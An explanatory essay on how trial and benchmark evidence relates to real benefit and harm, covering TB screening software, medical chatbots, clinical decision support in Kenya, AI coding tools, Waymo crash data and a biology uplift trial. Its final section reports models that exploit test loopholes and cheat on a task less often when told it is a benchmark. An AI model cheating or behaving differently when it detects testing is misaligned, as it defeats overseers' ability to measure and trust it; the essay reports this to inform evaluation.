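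In either case, the number of people who start treatment is a poor guide to benefit when those people differ between groups. TB-NEAT treated 42% of one group and 43% of the other, even though more of the second group had TB. A positive test is an even worse surrogate for benefit, because in XTEND positive results rose by about half after adjustment while treatment did not rise.

Katamba and colleagues nevertheless think that future trials in community clinics should concentrate on diagnosis and treatment, because no single trial is likely to be large enough to measure deaths. They have a good practical case, and a carefully chosen surrogate outcome can avoid some of these problems. Counting people with confirmed TB who start treatment is better than counting everyone who starts treatment. Comparing how many people in each group still have untreated TB some weeks later, as MacPherson and colleagues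 did in PROSPECT, is better still, because it accounts for people whose TB was found through usual care in the meantime.

### Replacing a radiologist or starting to screen

Equal accuracy may be enough when CAD takes over X-ray reading from a radiologist. In a clinic where a radiologist reads every X-ray, staff might give an Xpert test to everyone with a suspicious one. If CAD flags the same people, they get the same tests and drugs on the same day, so the formula gives no extra cases, no extra false positives and no change in deaths. The benefit is that the radiologist has time for other work, and a clinic doesn't need a trial with 50,000 patients to confirm that.

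Prentice's condition is also easy to meet here if the surrogate is the group of people who go on to have a sputum test. The choice between CAD and a radiologist has almost no way to affect TB deaths except by changing who is in that group.

In practice, CAD and the radiologist will flag somewhat different people, even if their sensitivity is the same. Suppose each detects 90 of 100 cases, but CAD alone detects five early cases and the radiologist alone detects five advanced ones. Replacing the radiologist with CAD would leave sensitivity unchanged but make patients worse off, because people with advanced disease are more likely to die soon. Researchers can check for this without a trial by having both read the same X-rays and reporting the results separately for mild and severe disease. They also need to check that staff act on a CAD flag as readily as on a radiologist's report, and that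 somebody still looks for heart disease and other conditions.

The argument fails if the clinic never had a radiologist, because matching a radiologist's accuracy doesn't show how much better CAD is than what the clinic did before.

Accuracy alone cannot show whether CAD will reduce deaths when it is the reason to start screening people who feel well. Screening could find many extra cases, but an accuracy study cannot show how many of these people would soon have gone to a clinic, how many would have recovered without treatment, or how much the rest would benefit from earlier treatment. Trials of TB drugs mostly enrolled people who were already ill, so their results may not apply to the extra cases, as Lord and colleagues' condition requires. False positives are also a greater concern because TB is rarer in this group.

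ACT3 makes a benefit from CAD screening more plausible. But its staff asked everyone for sputum, whereas a CAD programme would test only people with a suspicious X-ray and so would miss some cases. The programme might make up for this by reaching more people for the same money. A ministry can't assume that a single visit from an X-ray van would achieve what three yearly rounds of screening did in Ca Mau.

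### Are trials too slow for software?

Critics often object that software changes too quickly for trials to be useful. PROSPECT began in 2018 with version 5 of CAD4TB, and its results appeared in 2021. CASTLE used version 6, and by the time its results appeared in 2024, researchers were already testing version 7. A health ministry that waits for a trial may get evidence about a product it can no longer buy, and if screening works, people will have died during the wait.

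The objection is a strong argument against repeating a trial for each new version, but a weaker one against running any trial at all. Most of the terms in the formula don't depend on the software. If a trial shows that half the people found by screening would otherwise have gone undiagnosed for a year, that remains roughly true after the manufacturer releases an update. The new version replaces the old one just as CAD can replace a radiologist, so it needs an accuracy study to show that, at a suitable threshold, it finds the same kinds of cases.

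Trials can also be faster if they are part of a rollout that is going to happen anyway. XTEND enrolled all its participants between June and November 2012, because South Africa was already installing the machines and could not equip every laboratory at once. The control laboratories got theirs about six months after enrolment ended.

In a stepped-wedge trial, every site eventually gets the new test, in an order chosen at random. During the rollout, researchers can compare sites that have switched with sites that are still waiting. In one such trial, with over 24,000 patients, fourteen laboratories in Brazil switched from microscopy to Xpert. Trajman, Durovni and colleagues (2015) later reported the treated patients' outcomes in *Impact on Patients’ Treatment Outcomes of XpertMTB/RIF Implementation*. Botswana also introduced Xpert in stages, and researchers used this for the trial in *Tuberculosis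 treatment outcomes among people living with HIV diagnosed using Xpert MTB/RIF*.

These designs have their own problems. Deaths may fall during a stepped rollout because HIV treatment is improving, which would make the new test look better unless the analysis allows for it. With only 14 or 20 laboratories, the groups can differ by chance. They can also differ because staff behave differently once they have the new test, as happened in XTEND. Even when a trial is quick, its results can be slow to appear. XTEND's came out nearly three years after enrolment ended.

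Modelling is faster than a trial and can compare more options. *Modeling the patient and health system impacts of alternative xpert® MTB/RIF algorithms* compared eight ways of testing for TB in Addis Ababa and projected that using Xpert for everyone would bring treatment forward by an average of 7.8 days. But such projections depend on assumptions about usual care. Di Tanna and colleagues point out that early cost-effectiveness models of Xpert took their treatment benefits from observational studies, and that high-quality studies have not confirmed those benefits. A modeller who assumes that everyone missed by microscopy goes untreated will predict far too many lives saved. In TB-NEAT, 68% of these patients were treated anyway, and using that figure would reduce the predicted number of lives saved by about two thirds.

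Programmes can also monitor CAD after they introduce it. They can track how many people the software flags, how many of those have TB and how many start treatment, and they can test a random sample of people with low scores. This would quickly reveal if a new version of the software flagged far fewer people at the old threshold. Monitoring is good at detecting problems, but without a comparison group it can't show that patients are better off than they would have been without CAD.

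The amount of evidence required should therefore depend on the decision. A programme that already screens with CAD and wants to change products can reasonably rely on an accuracy study, a new threshold and careful monitoring. A ministry that is about to start screening has more to learn. If it plans to equip 200 districts over three years, most of them will have to wait anyway, so it could choose the order by lottery and compare untreated TB and deaths in districts that have started with those in districts that have not.

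## What benchmarks say about the benefit of general-purpose AI

A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can answer medical questions, write software and do many other text-based tasks. According to *Real-World AI Evaluation* (Schwartz and Waters, 2026), organisations deciding whether to use one typically look at capability benchmarks because these produce numbers and are easy to run at scale. But as with CAD, several steps separate a benchmark score from any benefit.

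| Step | CAD for TB | Chatbot for medical advice | AI for programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on a fixed test | Sensitivity and specificity on stored X-rays | Share of exam questions answered correctly | Share of coding tasks that pass automatic checks |
| Use by a person | Staff see the score | Someone describes their symptoms and reads the reply | A developer asks for code and checks it |
| Decision | Sputum test and treatment | Stay at home, see a doctor or call an ambulance | Add the code to a product and release it |
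| Outcome | Fewer deaths, less illness | Recovery | Software that people find useful |

A chatbot depends on its user more than CAD does, because CAD reads an image from a machine while a chatbot reads whatever the user types. The user can therefore cause a mistake before the model answers, for example by leaving out information, as well as afterwards.

### Chatbots and medical advice

MedQA, a common medical benchmark, consists of multiple-choice questions from doctors' licensing exams. The pass mark is about 60%, and language models now get nearly perfect scores on such exams. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the models' medical knowledge helps people who are not doctors.

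Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student with a sudden, severe headache. They agreed on the best course of action for each, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed conditions that could explain the symptoms. The researchers randomly assigned 1,298 adults in the UK to use one of three chatbots or, in the control group, whatever they would normally use at home. Most of the control group used an internet search or their own knowledge. Each person worked through one or two scenarios, for a total of 600 answers per group.

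The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone chose the right action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Model alone named a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model named one while talking to a user | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |

People who used the chatbots named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases, whichever model they used. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high (95% confidence interval 1.45 to 2.13). If chatbot users named one in a third of cases, the control group did so in about 47%. Chatbot users chose the right action in fewer than 44.2% of cases, and the control group did about as well.

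Users failed to get some of the correct answers because they left out information. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read, the user's first message described only part of the problem. The models also made mistakes. Two users described symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words, and the chatbot told one of them to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

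Even when a model named the right condition, users often did not pick it out. The chatbots suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34% of these were correct. Users listed conditions in their final answers, and 38.7% of those were correct, which is little better than picking at random from the chatbots' suggestions.

Benchmark scores did not predict these problems. Bean and colleagues scored each model on 236 MedQA questions about the conditions in their scenarios and found that the scores were largely unrelated to how well the model's users did. In several cases, a model got over 80% of the questions on a topic right while its users got under 20% of the matching scenarios right. MedQA is therefore a poor guide to which medical problems people will handle well with a chatbot. The study included only three models, too few to show whether people get better help from models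 with higher overall scores.

The researchers also replaced the human users with a language model that played the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people did, and they struggled with different scenarios. A developer who relied on them would have been too optimistic and tried to fix the wrong problems.

The participants were not ill, and someone with a real headache might describe it more carefully, or might panic. The models date from 2024, and today's are much more capable. A better model could ask about symptoms the user left out and give one clear recommendation, which would address both main problems. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to current chatbots, but the study is still good evidence that users can fail to learn an answer that the model is able to give.

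### Where the correct answers were lost

*Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2026) uses data from this trial to estimate how much each step contributed to the fall from 95% to 34%. It argues that any benchmark relies on assumptions about how people will use the model, and divides these into two kinds.

Task assumptions are about the conversation, for example that users describe their symptoms as fully as a doctor would. Researchers can test them by checking whether prompts and replies follow the same pattern in the benchmark as in real use. Outcome assumptions are about what happens outside the conversation, for example that users act on correct advice. Testing them requires data on what people decide or what happens to them.

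The method is to drop the assumptions one at a time and record how far performance falls:

performance in use − benchmark score = Γ₁ + Γ₂ + Γ₃ + …

Each Γ (gamma) is the change from dropping one assumption. The last column of the table instead shows the share of remaining correct answers lost at each step.

| Who writes the prompt and who answers | Relevant condition named | Points lost | Share of remaining answers lost |
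|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors write one full prompt, the model answers | 95% | – | – |
| Users write one prompt, the model answers | 83% | 12 | 13% |
| Users have a conversation, the model answers | 64% | 19 | 23% |
| Users have a conversation and give their own answer | 34% | 30 | 47% |

The task part of the gap is 31 points (12 + 19) and the outcome part is 30, so Raman and colleagues conclude that better benchmarks could close only about half of it. A benchmark with prompts from real users and full conversations would have given a more realistic 64%. Researchers could measure the further drop to 34% only by observing what people did with the advice.

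The equal split is less certain than it looks, because Raman and colleagues did not measure the outcome part directly, and it includes everything that the first two steps leave unexplained. They also note that the size of each step can depend on the order in which the assumptions are dropped. Bean and colleagues' figures provide a rough check. On average, the models named a relevant condition in 69% of conversations, so about 26 points were lost before that point and 34 or 35 after it. This is close enough to support the general conclusion.

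Subtracting percentages also hides how much the last step, users adopting the correct answer, matters. If the other shares stayed the same, a model that was right every time when given the full scenario would raise users' final score only from 34% to about 36%. The score would rise to 64% if users instead adopted every correct answer that came up in conversation. In the TB screening example, raising attendance similarly helped more than improving the software.

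The "outcome" here is only an answer on a form. A real patient would also have to get to a doctor, receive the right treatment and benefit from it. A study that followed patients through these steps could find a much larger outcome part.

Raman and colleagues propose that benchmark designers publish a card listing their assumptions about, for example, who wrote the questions and whether the model makes the final decision. A hospital could then check which assumptions hold on its wards, test the doubtful ones with a small sample of conversations, and reserve larger studies for assumptions that depend on people's behaviour. Nobody has yet shown that such cards lead to better decisions.

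Abaluck and colleagues studied health workers who had advice from a language model. The workers reconsidered their diagnoses and the tests they ordered, and rated the AI-assisted notes more favourably. But they became no better at giving tests, such as those for malaria, to the patients who needed them.

### AI advice in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of training and a year of supervised practice. Penda built a tool called AI Consult into its electronic records. As the officer types, OpenAI's GPT-4o checks the notes, tests, diagnosis and prescriptions and returns a green, yellow or red signal. The officer has to acknowledge a red alert but can ignore its advice.

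*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) compared 39,849 visits to officers with and without the AI tool. Penda randomly chose which officers at each clinic got it. A panel of 108 doctors rated a sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which officers had the tool. OpenAI paid for the study, and several of its staff were co-authors.

With AI Consult, diagnostic errors fell by 16% and treatment errors by 13%. The published figures imply a drop from about 35 to 29 diagnostic errors per 100 visits, and from about 57 to 49 treatment errors. However, the doctors judged written records, and officers with the tool wrote longer notes, so some of the apparent improvement may have come from better descriptions of the same care. The ratings were also quite subjective. Two doctors rating the same visit agreed about errors only somewhat more often than they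 would by chance.

The benefit depended heavily on how staff used the tool. In the first month, treatment errors fell by only 4%, which could be due to chance. Officers who could see the red alerts left about as many unresolved as colleagues who couldn't. Penda then made the tool faster, coached the officers and showed them how they compared with their peers. The share of visits that ended with an unresolved red alert fell to 20%, compared with 40% among officers who couldn't see the alerts. The clinics used GPT-4o throughout, so its benchmark scores could not have predicted the difference between the first month and the next seven weeks.

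The results for patients were much less clear. Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group. This difference could easily be due to chance, and about 60% of patients had no follow-up data.

Patients' behaviour can also be a misleading measure of the quality of care. Among patients who received an inappropriate medicine, 7.9% sought more care elsewhere, compared with 12.3% of those who received only appropriate ones. Some patients presumably wanted a medicine they did not need. If AI Consult stopped officers from prescribing such medicines, care would improve but more patients might leave dissatisfied.

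A later trial at Penda was designed to measure patients' outcomes. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and followed their patients for 14 days. Experts judged that treatment had failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the other group (2.0%).

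The raw rate of treatment failure was slightly higher with AI, but after adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower. The two results can differ because the groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. One clinic had 1,088 patients in the AI group and 401 in the other group, while another had 90 and 585. If treatment fails more often at some clinics, the raw comparison partly reflects which clinics patients attended. The confidence interval for the adjusted odds ratio, 0.55 to 1.08, includes 1, which would mean no effect.

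As in the first study, the records improved. Experts reviewed 2,000 visits, and the odds that they judged the diagnosis appropriate were 74% higher with AI. The treatment plans improved by a similar amount. But AI made no clear difference to how officers prescribed antibiotics for fever, treated high blood pressure or diagnosed malnutrition in children.

Officers often disregarded good advice. Experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged 92% safe and appropriate, but officers fully followed only 20% and partly followed another 57%. The Vietnamese doctors who read X-rays alongside CAD also dismissed many of its flags, but nobody in that study checked which flags were right.

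The AI also had little room to improve outcomes, because treatment succeeded for 98% of patients without it. Many people who visit a primary care clinic would get better whatever the officer did. Penda's standard care was unusually good. Some years earlier, simple computer reminders and other measures had raised the share of care that followed guidelines from 40% to over 90%. The same tool might help more in a clinic with weaker care, provided staff used it.

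The best estimate is that AI Consult prevented five treatment failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from preventing 13 to causing one. By the formula used for the TB trials, detecting a fall in the treatment failure rate from 2.0% to 1.5% would take about 21,600 patients, more than twice as many as the trial had. Accounting for similarities among patients of the same officer would require even more.

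Rare benefits are especially hard to see in a trial's average results. Michigan Public (2026) reported on a clinical officer who credited AI Consult with helping her recognise signs of a heart defect in an infant, and said she would otherwise have sent the child home. A specialist confirmed the defect and started treatment. This may have mattered enormously to the family, but one such case would barely change the failure rate in a trial of 9,000 patients, and might not change it at all within 14 days.

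The model behind AI Consult cost about four cents per patient, and spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents. If that saving holds up and the other costs are low, a clinic could reasonably use the tool without proof that it makes patients healthier.

### Programming

A typical coding benchmark gives a model a small, well-defined task and checks automatically whether the code works. Controlled experiments with people have often used isolated tasks too, and *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers completed them 21–56% faster with AI. But in a 2025 trial by the research organisation METR, experienced open-source developers were 19% slower with AI. The tools have since improved a great deal, and newer studies have found large gains, at least in the amount of code produced.

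In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with someone who had been similarly active a year earlier. The tools fell into three generations: autocomplete, agents that edit code alongside the developer, and agents that complete a task on their own. The table shows the combined effect of adopting all three.

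| What the developer produced | Multiple of the level without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (changes proposed for review) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases (versions packaged for users) | 1.3 |

Commits rose by 180% but releases by only 30%. Demirer and colleagues think the gap is because people still have to review the code and decide what to release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the AI's output and human effort, so one is a poor replacement for the other.

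To see what this implies, suppose code and human effort count equally at one stage of the work, and both start at 1. An elasticity of 0.25 gives

output = [½ × code⁻³ + ½ × effort⁻³]^(−1/3).

Doubling the code raises output by 21%, and unlimited code raises it by only 26%, because human effort stays the same. Doubling both would double the output. The equal weights are only illustrative, but the example shows why a large improvement in a model can produce a small improvement in the finished product.

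More app releases do not necessarily benefit anyone. Demirer and colleagues studied four app marketplaces and found moderately more new apps overall, but no increase in how much people used new apps in their first three months. Many of the extra apps may be poor, or people may need more time to find the good ones. The data also exclude software that companies build for their own use, where some of the largest benefits could be.

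In June 2025, one company's chief technology officer made a measure of activity a goal by asking staff to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. He and colleagues followed 802 of the company's developers. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. Their main estimate, which accounts for company-wide changes, is that developers who used AI produced 1.46 times as many pull requests as they would have without it. The tools were not randomly assigned, so the exact effect is uncertain.

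The typical pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, and a larger share added features or fixed bugs, so developers did not reach the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. The proportion that the company later reversed did not rise, but with about three times as many pull requests in total, a constant proportion still means about three times as many reversals.

The extra work fell on reviewers. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person dropped from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from one dropped from about 39% to 21%. Automated review largely filled the gap. A stable reversal rate is reassuring about serious, obvious faults, but less so about code that works today and that nobody at the company understands well enough to change next year. The study did not measure whether customers got a better product.

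### A general explanation and its limits

Mondal and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured*, argue that such gaps have common causes. They collected 28 cases from medicine, education, software and law and identified three problems:

- Proxy displacement, in which developers measure something convenient and treat it as the thing that matters.
- Temporal collapse, in which they measure performance at one moment and assume it will last.
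- Distributional concealment, in which a good average hides poor results for some people or places.

Proxy displacement fits all the examples above. Exam scores were a surrogate for good advice, tidy records for healthy patients, and pull requests for useful software, just as treatment starts were a surrogate in the TB trials.

The evidence on temporal collapse is more mixed. Mondal and Bhardwaj say that one-off measurements systematically overstate how useful a system is. At Penda, a one-off measurement in the first month would have understated it, because the reduction in treatment errors later tripled. Officers also seemed to learn from the tool. The share of AI-group visits in which the first alert was red fell from 45% to 35%, while it barely changed in the other group. Officers may have become better clinicians, or only better at writing notes that avoided red alerts. Mondal and Bhardwaj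 are right to ask for a test without AI Consult, which could distinguish between these explanations.

Averages hid large differences at the software company. The heaviest users of AI roughly tripled their output, while light users gained nothing. Some of this difference may be because productive people had more use for the tools. The gain was 44% in newer code but 12% in older code, and the 12% gain could be due to chance. A company whose products run mostly on old code should therefore expect a smaller gain than average. CAD similarly performs worse in people with scars from earlier TB.

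Mondal and Bhardwaj propose measuring utility, which they define as the change in a person's ability to reach a goal:

utility = capability after using the AI − capability before.

They allow "before" to mean either the person's earlier ability or what the person can do without help at the same time. Neither is quite the same as usual care. Someone with a chatbot might do better than someone with no help and still do worse than someone with a search engine, which most people already have. Bean and colleagues needed their control group to discover that chatbot users were worse at naming conditions than people who used their normal methods.

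In some settings, a tool can also meet the definition without measurably improving patients' health. Penda's officers became more capable on paper, so the tool had utility for them, but their patients were not measurably healthier. Under the framework, evaluators are already meant to list everyone a system affects, and it works better if they then measure patients' health directly rather than infer it from officers' ability.

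The 28 cases include problems that need different solutions. In one, a widely used hospital model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, missed 67% of patients with the condition despite strong results in internal validation. A better accuracy study could have revealed that the model was inaccurate in practice. But GPT-4o's advice at Penda was mostly good, so a better accuracy study would not have explained why patients' outcomes hardly changed. Because the cases were examples of failure, they cannot show how often a high benchmark score is followed by a real benefit.

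### What benchmarks are good for

A developer can run a benchmark in hours and repeat it on every new version. Every model gets the same questions, so their scores are comparable. Trials of general-purpose AI, like trials of CAD, are too slow to repeat for every version. The Penda trial tested GPT-4o, which was already an old model when the trial came out in 2026.

Low scores can also help people avoid pointless or risky trials. If a model given all the information named a relevant condition in only 20% of Bean and colleagues' scenarios, it would be unlikely to help members of the public, who can name one in about 47% without it. There would then be little reason to test it on patients.

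However, a low score rules out a system only if the system would replace something better. A model that spots only a few of a clinician's mistakes could still be a useful addition, like the urine test for TB, as long as its false alarms don't take up too much time.

More capable AI has brought measurable benefits in programming. Demirer and colleagues found that autocomplete raised software releases by about 10%, while all three generations of tools together raised them by 30%. The gains also followed the timing of major model launches, which suggests that better models caused some of them. A study of one company by He and colleagues found no clear extra gain for AI users after three model launches, but few developers there still worked without AI, so the comparison was imprecise. It would also have missed any benefit that reached both groups at once.

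Raman and colleagues suggest that benchmarks work better for coding than for medicine because developers can test code in a setting much like the one where it will run. Developers can learn from such tests whether the code works, but they learn less about whether a colleague can review it in time or whether anyone wants the program. Most of the gain was lost at those later steps.

Testing a model with people can be quick and inexpensive. Bean and colleagues paid each participant £2.25, or about £2,900 in total, and collected their data in less than eight weeks. A company that trains language models can afford to repeat such a study for each major version. The study could show whether users understand the advice before patients rely on it, though it would not measure anyone's health.

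Benchmarks are most informative when an organisation already knows that a system helps and wants to replace the model inside it. Penda designed AI Consult so that it could switch models easily. If a larger trial showed that the tool benefits patients, Penda could use benchmark scores to shortlist successors to GPT-4o. It would then need to check that each model answers quickly enough, since it had found that officers could use the advice only if it arrived before they told the patient what to do. It would also need to check how many red alerts each model produces, because officers may start to ignore them all if there are too many.

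## What benchmarks say about safety

People also use benchmark scores to argue that a high-scoring system is safe to rely on, or that a system with high scores on dangerous tasks, such as laboratory work with viruses, will lead to real-world harm. Neither claim follows from the score alone. Similarly, WHO treats the accuracy of CAD and its clinical utility as separate questions.

The harm from relying on a system is roughly

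expected harm = uses × failure rate × share of failures nobody catches × harm per uncaught failure.

A benchmark helps to estimate only how often a system fails. Suppose a system fails in 2% of uses and staff catch 95% of its mistakes. A newer system fails in 0.5% of uses, but staff trust it more and catch only half of its mistakes. Uncaught mistakes rise from 0.1% of uses to 0.25%, so the more accurate system does more harm. A system with a mediocre score can also be safer than it looks if somebody checks its work or it replaces something worse.

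For a dangerous capability, the calculation is

extra harm = attempts × (chance of success with AI − chance without it) × harm per success.

A benchmark score measures what a model can do when an expert writes the questions. The people who might misuse the model may not be experts, so the score does not estimate any of these terms.

### Average accuracy and consistency

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people can answer easily. One question asks how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants.

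The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. They averaged 85.8% when they had to be right across repeated tries and close variants of the questions. All five scored 100% when allowed several attempts, so they could solve these problems but did not do so every time.

Some of the drop occurs because the chance of at least one error grows with the number of answers. If a model is right 97% of the time and its errors are independent, it will get four answers in a row right 89% of the time (0.97⁴) and 20 in a row right only 54% of the time. This matters for AI agents, which carry out long tasks where one wrong step can spoil the rest.

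These figures probably overstate the failure rate for everyday questions, because Kelly and colleagues built each group around a question that at least one of five models had got wrong at least once in four tries. Most of the wrong answers (73%) involved visual perception, so a business that uses a model to sort emails should expect fewer failures than the average, and one that uses it to inspect photographs should expect more.

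Average accuracy also counts every error equally. Suppose one chatbot makes 200 mistakes in 10,000 answers, all of them trivial, while another makes 50, including five in which it tells someone having a heart attack to stay at home. The second scores higher (99.5% compared with 98%), but most people would rather use the first.

### The rule of three

The most serious failures may be too rare to appear in a benchmark at all. A perfect score on a test of *n* questions does not mean that the failure rate is zero. If the true rate is *p* and failures are independent, the chance of seeing none is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives a 95% upper limit:

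highest plausible failure rate ≈ 3 ÷ *n*.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. The table shows what it implies for a system that has not failed so far.

| Trials without a failure | Failure rate could be as high as | Failures this allows in a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 544 | 0.55% | 5,500 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

A model with a perfect score on Humanity's First Exam could still fail thousands of times in a million uses. To show that a failure happens less than once in a million uses, a developer would need about three million trials without one.

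The rule also assumes that each trial provides new information. The 544 questions form 136 groups of four variants. If a model that solves one variant always solves the other three, the test amounts to only 136 trials, and the upper limit rises from 0.55% to 2.2%.

The trials also have to resemble real use, and someone has to notice every failure. A developer could ask a chatbot a million complete, well-written medical questions and learn little about how it responds to a frightened user who leaves out half the symptoms.

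### Waymo's crash record

Counting what happens when people use a system gives more direct evidence of safety. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, compares its cars' crashes with those of human drivers. It says its cars were in 841 fewer crashes that caused injuries, a reduction of 82% (Slashdot, *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%*, 2026), over 271 million miles (Loupia, *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*, 2026). These figures imply about 185 injury crashes, where human drivers would have had about 1,025.

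Waymo compares its cars with the average human driver over the same distance in the areas where the cars operate, and counts crashes regardless of who was at fault. The human rate comes from police-reported crashes and official mileage figures for the same types of vehicle and road (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*). Waymo (2025) also adjusts this rate for where its cars do most of their driving. Location makes a large difference: on surface streets, drivers in Memphis are involved in fatal crashes at 8.4 times the rate of drivers in Boston, according to Waymo research quoted in CleanTechnica's *Waymo Gets Scientific* (2026).

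Comparing Waymo's cars with the average driver is a reasonable way to judge whether they make roads safer, but that average includes people who are drunk, tired or driving old cars. A sober professional in a new car with automatic braking would be harder to beat. The effect on safety also depends on how passengers would otherwise have travelled, which is the equivalent of usual care, so someone who would have taken the bus may be no safer.

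Waymo has an interest in the result, so independent studies are valuable. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers, studied about 50 million miles of Waymo's driving. It found 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68% fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). As with CAD, a good average does not guarantee the same result in another city. The reduction was 76% in Phoenix and 71% in Los Angeles but only 35% in San Francisco, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026).

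A good overall record can also hide a specific danger. Sataua (2026) reports in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* that in November 2026 California called Waymo's cars an "imminent hazard" and took them off its freeways after repeated incidents in construction zones. This does not contradict the crash figures. Waymo says its human benchmarks are for surface streets, so they are of little use for comparing its cars with human drivers on a freeway.

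The record is also much weaker evidence about deaths than about injuries. Suppose human drivers have one fatal crash per 100 million miles. Even if Waymo's cars had driven 271 million miles without a fatal crash, the rule of three would put the 95% upper limit on their fatal crash rate at 1.1 per 100 million miles, about the same as the human rate. We can therefore have very good evidence about a system's common harms and almost none about its rare ones.

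### A laboratory trial of dangerous capabilities

Language models outperform experts on some biology benchmarks, raising concern that they could help untrained people make biological weapons. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested how much the models help in a real laboratory. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and randomly assigned them to use the internet either alone or with the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous requests.

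Over eight weeks, participants worked on five tasks modelled on the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The main outcome was completing the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI completed them (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a risk ratio of 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62).

A second study from the same month, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), found that access to AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17% on tasks done entirely on computers. The two studies used different tasks, so the comparison is imperfect, but it suggests that much of the benefit can be lost when novices have to make an experiment work in a laboratory. Participants in the laboratory trial, with or without AI, rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because manual skills are easier to learn from video than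 from text.

Biology experts and skilled forecasters also overestimated the effect before the trial. They predicted that 27% of people with AI and 12% of those without it would complete the core tasks.

However, the models may still have made a difference. Like PROSPECT, the trial had far fewer successes than the researchers had planned for. By the formula used for the TB trials, detecting a doubling of the success rate from 6.6% would take about 640 people, over four times as many as took part. There were also signs of a smaller benefit. In the cell-growing task, 69% of people with AI succeeded and 55% of those without it did, a difference that just missed statistical significance. People with AI also tended to get further through the procedures. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

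When the possible harm is a catastrophe, the top of that range matters more than whether the result is statistically significant. Suppose people make ten serious attempts a year to cause a pandemic, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing a million people. If AI makes success 1.4 times as likely, it adds about 4,000 expected deaths a year, and at 2.62 times it adds about 16,000. These inputs are invented, but they show why a result that would be disappointing for a medical tool may not be reassuring when the tool could help someone cause a pandemic.

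The trial is also weak evidence about later models. It ended in August 2025, and today's models are much more capable. Some participants struggled because the models gave them wrong answers, and newer models may make fewer of these mistakes. Newer models may help less with learning manual skills, although a model that could watch someone work and correct them might help with that too. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as an estimate of the worst case, which could involve more skilled users or models connected to specialised tools.

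In other ways, the trial was easier than the real work would be. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to obtain the materials or combine the steps into a complete project, so success in the trial would not have shown that someone could make a weapon.

The *International AI Safety Report* by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) notes that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 after their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. The laboratory results do not show that this caution was a mistake, because the companies could not have known them at the time and the results still allow for a substantial effect.

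### Models that behave differently in tests

CAD gives an X-ray the same score in an accuracy study as in a clinic, but a language model may behave differently if its input contains signs of a test. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in tests. They warn that developers could therefore fail to detect a dangerous capability before releasing a model.

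*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a small experiment that tempted Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 to cheat on a task. The model took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the instructions began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The line made little difference to the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. The author calls the work very tentative, and it covers a single task. If the pattern held on other tasks, a developer who tested Fable 5.2 in obviously artificial settings would underestimate how often it cheats by a factor of about five.

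More testing of the same kind would not correct this error. Three thousand trials without a failure indicate a failure rate below 0.1% only in situations that the model processes similarly to those trials.

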